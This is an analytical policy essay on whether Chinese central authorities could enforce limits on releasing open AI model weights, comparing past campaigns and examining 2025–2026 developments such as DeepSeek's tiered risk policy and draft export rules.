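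On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and Ant, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Central regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives on 2 November, and the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's listing the next day, two days before trading was due to begin. In April 2021 the national market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, for stopping merchants from selling on rival sites. The central bank ordered Ant to restructure.

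Hangzhou had no formal say in any of these decisions. It may have objected in private, but the campaign continued for more than two years. By October 2022 Alibaba, which is based in Hangzhou, had lost over three-quarters of its peak market value, partly because of the pandemic and stronger competitors. An order to withhold Qwen's weights would hurt the company much less.

The centre also punished Hangzhou's Party secretary, Zhou Jiangyong. The CCDI announced an investigation of him in August 2021 and later accused him of colluding with business interests and encouraging the "disorderly expansion of capital". After the announcement, Hangzhou told nearly 25,000 officials to check themselves for improper ties to companies. In 2023 a court in Anhui gave Zhou a suspended death sentence for taking more than 180 million yuan in bribes.

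Zhou, like Xiao, was convicted of corruption, not of disobeying an economic policy. An honest official who interpreted a rule on model weights leniently would probably face a lighter penalty, such as a demotion. But officials who work closely with successful companies can seldom be sure what investigators would find, so the campaign probably frightened honest officials too.

Zhejiang's cooperation and the losses at its most famous company evidently did not prevent the promotion of the province's leader. Yuan Jiajun, who was Party secretary of Zhejiang during most of the campaign, joined the Politburo in October 2022, though he had other qualifications, including a career in the space programme.

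Hangzhou had not openly defended Ant and Alibaba, but it helped them recover once the centre had relaxed. In late 2022 a city-owned company agreed to take 10% of Ant's consumer-finance business as part of the restructuring, and in January 2023 the city signed a cooperation agreement with Alibaba. Hangzhou could treat DeepSeek the same way, by enforcing an order to withhold weights and then helping to replace the lost business.

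### How far the cases apply to open weights

The table compares these cases with a possible order to withhold weights. "Reversibility" means whether the authorities can undo a breach after they discover it.

| | Pollution rules | Mining ban | Platform campaign | Order to withhold weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of a breach | High near monitors, low elsewhere | High for large sites, low for small ones | High for public business practices | High for open releases, low for private sharing |
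| Number of firms | Many thousands | Many, often small or hidden | A few dozen large platforms | A dozen or so main developers |
| Clarity of the order | Numerical targets, with local choice of methods | Vague in 2018, plain in 2021 | Broad aims, then specific demands on each firm | Clear for a full ban, less so for a test of danger |
| Central priority | Higher after 2003 and again after 2013 | Low in 2018, high in 2021 | High from late 2020 to 2022 | Unknown; the centre now promotes open models |
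| Reversibility | Partial; pollution can stop, but its damage may last | High; officials can cut the power | High for most conduct | None once others have copied the weights |

Pollution rules are the weakest comparison for an outright ban on open releases, because factories could hide their breaches, unlike a lab that publishes openly. They are a closer comparison for an order that depends on safety tests, since officials would be judging something the centre could not easily see. Even then, inspectors have many chances to catch a factory that pollutes every day, but only one to stop a release.

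The cryptocurrency mining ban shows how quickly provinces can act, but they had help from electricity companies, which could switch off a site whether or not its owner cooperated. Nobody can use a power cut to stop a lab from releasing model weights without also shutting down its other work. The centre also wanted to eliminate mining, whereas it would want DeepSeek and Moonshot to keep building models, so it could not simply close them.

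Hidden mining is also less of a problem for the comparison than it seems, because a miner can earn coins in secret but a lab that released weights in secret would gain none of the fame or customers that make openness worthwhile.

The platform campaign is the closest parallel to the AI labs in the number and type of companies. It suggests that the centre could deal directly with Alibaba or DeepSeek without relying on Hangzhou. But regulators had months to investigate Alibaba's treatment of merchants and could then order it to stop, whereas they would have to block a release of model weights before it happened. They did stop Ant's listing in time, but a listing needs a stock exchange's approval and has a public date, while a lab can upload weights at any time.

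Local officials might also enforce an order too strictly, a possibility that all these cases leave out. Teets finds that officials under heavy pressure alternate between failing to act and complying excessively. In September 2021, some provinces cut electricity to factories, and in the north-east even to homes, as they faced coal shortages and strict energy targets. A provincial office that feared blame for one dangerous release might likewise hold back models that the order allowed.

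## Why releases continued in 2025 and 2026

Chinese labs kept publishing model weights throughout 2025 and 2026, although the centre had the means to stop them. This may be because the centre wants open models, its ministries disagree about limits, the labs profit from openness, or local governments protect their labs. Only the last explanation would mean that cities such as Hangzhou had weakened central control, and it has the least evidence.

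### From R1 to the first talk of limits

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and the central leadership soon showed its approval. *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* (Thorbecke, 2025) reports that the lab's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Xi Jinping in February and had not appeared in public again by November.

In April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi stressed that China should achieve superiority in AI and improve its own chips and software, but he also called for new laws and risk monitoring, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Pandaily's *China's Next Wave* reports that he also wanted breakthroughs in open-source frameworks.

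Other companies followed DeepSeek. Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began publishing the weights of some of its main models, as Meinhardt and colleagues note. DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December 2025 and V4 on 24 April 2026, according to its *Transparency* page.

In April 2026, the American lab Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, and restricted it to selected American organisations. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that as Chinese labs caught up, China might also decide such models were too dangerous to release, especially in open form.

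### The July talks

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including some unreleased ones. The report, which The Straits Times published as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), relied on three unnamed people familiar with the talks.

The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and officials from the state planning commission attended. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai were among the companies present. Two of the sources said the participants discussed limits on both closed and open models. One said officials also considered making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups. The participants had not settled the scope of the limits, which might apply only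 to future models.

According to two of the sources, Chinese officials were deeply worried that the United States might use Mythos against China. But that does not fully explain why they would restrict Chinese models. In DigiChina's forum on that month's World AI Conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote that it was unclear whether the talk of export controls came from concern about AI safety or about losing technology and know-how. The motive matters for open weights because an official worried about safety could accept the release of a model that had passed its tests, but one worried about losing technology would object to releasing any leading model, however safe.

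The draft export rules of October 2026 were milder than the broadest limits officials had discussed in July, because they exempted online access and provided for automatic licences for open-sourcing. The companies may have persuaded the ministries to soften the rules, but officials raise many options in such meetings, so the central government may never have wanted the stricter limits.

### Xi's speech and the release of Kimi K3

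Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, ten days after the Reuters report. According to the official summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the first of his four points was to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", and the second was to keep AI secure and under human control. Xi also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He was criticizing the United States, but a Chinese lab or city could quote the phrase against a broad ban on publishing weights.

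The ministry's summary omits the end of the speech, where Xi quoted an old saying about adapting to circumstances and called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, reads the line on open source as a restatement of China's existing position, and had expected a leadership fully committed to open models to support them more strongly. On 8 July Xi had warned China's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", according to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026).

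Sheehan notes that people throughout the Chinese system use Xi's words to advance their own goals. A city could cite Xi's first point to argue for continued releases, and a ministry could cite his second to argue for stricter tests.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, the day before the speech. In blind tests by developers, it ranked first on a leaderboard for front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) presented the launch as underscoring Xi's message, and DigiChina called the timing "seemingly coordinated", but neither source shows that officials arranged it.

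Moonshot uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, according to Cheung and Wang. By then, officials had had eleven days to stop the release. The model was famous, its launch had coincided with Xi's visit to the conference, and the commerce ministry had been discussing limits on such models for more than a month. Officials therefore very probably knew about the planned release and let it go ahead.

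### Proposals to sort models into tiers

Some Chinese scholars want to keep most models open and restrict only the most dangerous. In May 2026 the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on the subject. Gu Lingyun of Peking University worried that neither developers nor regulators could trace weights after people had modified and shared them. Gu also called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty", because China would otherwise depend on foreign models that their owners could switch off.

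At the same roundtable, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers of basic technology would only have to file with a regulator. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers would in principle not open-source core technology that affected national security, or would do so only within a strictly controlled scope.

Another researcher, Huang Li, has proposed a list of models whose weights developers may not publish. It would include any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, or whose published weights could help someone find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The second criterion could cover many models, since most strong coding models can find some software flaws.

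These scholars' proposals are not binding. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who also favours tiers, led the drafting of a Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, which the academy produced as research rather than at the legislature's request. By late July, however, the state-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian was explaining the idea of tiers to a general audience.

The table compares Chen's proposal with the October draft and a policy DeepSeek published in December. The tiers do not match exactly because each scheme defines them differently.

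| Tier | Chen's proposal, May 2026 | Open releases under the October draft | DeepSeek's policy, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Filing with a regulator | No licence needed | L1: release after a safety assessment |
| Middle | Export controls and a security assessment | Automatic licence on filing | L2: extra risk analysis, safeguards and approval by a company committee |
| Highest | No open release in principle | No export | L3: release only with a documented safety margin |

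Chen's proposal and the ministries' draft differ most in the middle tier, which would include many of the leading open models. Chen's proposal would require frontier models to be examined before release, while the draft would grant an automatic licence. If the ministries replaced the automatic licence with a real assessment, their rules would be similar to Chen's.

### DeepSeek's rules for its own weights

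DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. It describes the policy as an internal framework for assessing its own models, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek approves the release of open weights separately from online service, and tests open weights without the filters it uses on its own servers.

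For each kind of risk, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model available and with the leading closed models. The new model is L1 if it is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, L2 if it equals or exceeds that model but falls short of the leading closed models, and L3 if it equals or exceeds the leading closed models. A model with middling overall scores could still be L3 for cyberattacks.

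Before publishing an L2 model, DeepSeek must reduce the risks and consider a phased release, according to ChinaTechNews. A new ethics committee must also approve the publication of L2 and L3 weights. The committee has at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and can invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

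DeepSeek's thresholds depend on what other labs have already published. If Moonshot released a stronger open model, that could move a DeepSeek model from L2 to L1, and DeepSeek could then publish it without the committee's approval. A city could similarly argue to the central government that holding back a Hangzhou model would gain little when a Beijing lab had already published a better one.

The policy could be a response to the draft export rules, which came out seven weeks earlier, but DeepSeek also had foreign customers to consider. The policy covers the same four kinds of risk that developers assess under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. The press accounts do not mention a request from Chinese officials.

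In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) questions whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and has not committed to publishing its full safety analyses for L3 models. If it withheld a model in 2027, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the committee had found a danger, managers wanted more revenue, or an official had intervened privately.

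### Four explanations

The table sets out what each explanation predicts and how well it fits these events.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The centre wants open models | Official praise and lenient rules, but a quick stop everywhere if the centre changes its mind | Xi's speech, the release of Kimi K3 and the promised automatic licences | The July talks on limiting open models |
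| Ministries disagree | Conflicting signals, delays and compromises | Talks on limits shortly before Xi's support for open source | Two ministries issued a joint draft within months |
| Labs gain commercially | Different choices by labs in the same city | Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max while DeepSeek continued to publish | Nothing, but it does not explain why the centre allowed the releases |
| Local governments protect their labs | Local lobbying, and more openness where a city has more at stake | Local awards and targets for open source | Z.ai has many local state investors but has been slower to publish than Moonshot |

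The first and third explanations complement each other. The labs had commercial reasons to release their models, and the central government had no strong reason to stop them. Neither explanation requires a local government to have resisted the central government.

### How firmly does the centre support open models?

Graham Webster, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks the central government has not decided how to balance openness against security. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could use legal or other means to stop companies from publishing weights. Officials must therefore have considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. But Xi's speech did not settle the matter for later models, because Xi put security beside openness, as Chinese leaders have done for years.

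Webster thinks officials are unlikely to crack down on open models over the risk that dissidents could use them to organise against the Party. The state already checks the identity of internet users and monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach many people. The best models can also require millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity.

Webster takes the risk of cyberattacks on Chinese interests more seriously. But American and British government testers had recently rated top Chinese models significantly behind in offensive cyber ability, which may help explain why officials had not acted. That assessment dates from the summer of 2026, and Chinese labs have since released stronger models.

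Cheung and Wang are more confident that controls are coming. They expect the central government to let labs publish basic models freely, require security reviews for frontier models and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. They base this on the scholars' proposals, the court's roundtable, the state media coverage and the commerce ministry's talks with companies. They acknowledge that in August these tiers were still only being discussed among scholars and in state media.

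The central government would also have reasons to keep most models open. In May 2026 Liang told investors that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it about two years behind. Publishing weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models and helps Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to them. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can also run an open model offline on secret data, and no foreign company can cut them off.

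The argument about secret data is weaker than it looks, because a lab could give a Chinese ministry the weights it needs without releasing them publicly. The argument about helping chipmakers has a similar weakness, since DeepSeek could give Huawei early access to a closed model. Developers abroad, however, need to be able to download a model to improve it.

A senior engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang another reason officials tolerate open releases. The engineer argued that most people lack the computing power to use the largest models in ways that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has enough, already has better models. Z.ai benefits from open releases, so the engineer is not a neutral source. The argument would also be weaker if Chinese models took the lead or became much cheaper to run.

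In their October draft, the ministries proposed different rules for ordinary, restricted and prohibited technology, as Cheung and Wang had predicted, but promised an automatic licence where the pair had expected a security review. The ministries could still tighten the final version, so Webster's question remains open. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) described the government as "making clear that it can" shut off the outflow, but not as doing so.

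### Did disagreement between ministries help the labs?

Several central bodies now help make AI policy, so disagreement between them is plausible. The science ministry took the lead after the 2017 national plan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). By 2026, however, the commerce ministry was leading the talks on limits, and the planning commission was preparing an action plan to help developing countries with AI.

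These bodies also compete for attention. The city of Shanghai runs the World AI Conference, and the foreign ministry handles its international side. The cyberspace administration has its own event, the World Internet Conference. Sheehan believes this rivalry affects how ministries take part in the Shanghai conference. The foreign ministry has an interest in free models it can offer to other countries, while the commerce ministry is responsible for stopping sensitive exports.

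But the planning commission does not clearly belong to either side. Its officials attended the meetings about limiting foreign access to models, and it published its plan for cooperation with developing countries on the day of Xi's speech. The commission may have wanted to share some models and restrict others. The commerce and science ministries issued a joint draft about three months after the talks became public, which suggests that any dispute was manageable.

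Reuters' sources described who attended the July talks and what they discussed, but not any disagreement between the ministries. Direct evidence of a dispute would be a ministry's written objection to limits on weights, or a draft that one ministry had weakened at another's request. If ministries did disagree, releases could have continued because nobody had the authority to stop them, even if some officials wanted to. That explanation is less likely for Kimi K3, because any official who wanted to block it would have had to do so just after Xi's speech publicly encouraging open source.

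### Labs in the same city made different choices

The commercial explanation best fits the differences between labs. Alibaba and DeepSeek are both in Hangzhou, but in November 2026 Alibaba withheld the weights of its largest new model while DeepSeek remained committed to open weights. In Beijing, ByteDance has kept its main models closed while Moonshot has published its largest. If city governments had decided which models to release, labs in the same city should have behaved more alike.

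A shortage of chips gives smaller labs another reason to publish their weights. Webster points out that these labs struggle to serve users while training their next models. When a customer runs Kimi K3 on its own machines, Moonshot gains a user without using any Moonshot chips, but loses the fees the customer might have paid.

Alibaba's timing also suggests that the July talks did not immediately deter companies from releasing weights. Alibaba attended the talks and then published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its largest model at the time, in August. It withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max in November, after the ministries had issued their draft, and it had commercial reasons for doing so.

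More labs may close their models without being ordered to. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China notes in DigiChina's forum that frontier models are becoming more expensive to train, which makes it more tempting for companies to charge for all access. Schaefer also expects more testing before releases and stricter rules on what companies may publish. If companies closed models for commercial reasons while the rules tightened, a fall in open releases would be weak evidence of how well the central government could enforce an order.

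### Did local governments protect their labs?

Of two Beijing labs, the one with more local state backing published its weights less freely, which is the opposite of what we would expect if local stakes had kept the weights open. Z.ai has the longest list of local state investors, including a fund controlled by the city, but it had not published the weights of GLM-5.4 by early December. Moonshot, which has no clearly identified city investor, published the weights of both K3 and K3.1 Pro within two weeks of launch. Two labs are too few to establish a pattern, however, and Z.ai was waiting for a safety evaluation.

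The published accounts of the July talks and the October draft do not describe local lobbying. Reuters names companies and central bodies, but no province or city. Cheung and Wang, who draw on many Chinese sources, explain official support for open weights without mentioning pressure from local governments.

Such silence is weak evidence, because Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, presided over the opening ceremony where Xi spoke and would hardly need to send the commerce ministry a written comment. But the companies had enough reason to ask for lenient rules themselves, so what is known about the draft can be explained without a city's intervention.

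### Local governments as the centre's helpers

Local officials have sometimes tightened control over the labs. In March 2025 The Information reported that Zhejiang officials were screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders, and that some of the lab's staff faced limits on foreign travel. In the July 2026 talks, central officials considered restricting who could fund AI start-ups across the industry. Zhejiang appears to have already done this informally for DeepSeek.

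Zhejiang's screening of investors shows that provincial officials could control access to DeepSeek when they wanted to, which would help the central government if it needed someone in Hangzhou to deliver and monitor an order. It does not show that the province would enforce an order to withhold weights. The province gave up little by screening investors, because DeepSeek was not looking for outside money at the time and keeping unwanted investors away protected both the company and the country's technology. It is also unclear whether the central government asked for the screening. Zhejiang later became an investor itself, putting provincial money into DeepSeek through a private fund.

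City money has also supported research on dangers that labs can cite to justify withholding weights. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city backs, wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. According to ChinaTechNews, the December policy of Hangzhou-based DeepSeek refers to the red lines in the framework's second version.

The laboratory has no power to stop a release, and city funding does not prove that city officials directed its safety work. The laboratory also publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in openness. But Shanghai has reasons to support both safety work and openness. According to Pandaily, Xi said in 2025 that the city should lead in AI development and governance. Its leaders could therefore present strict enforcement as part of the job Xi had given them.
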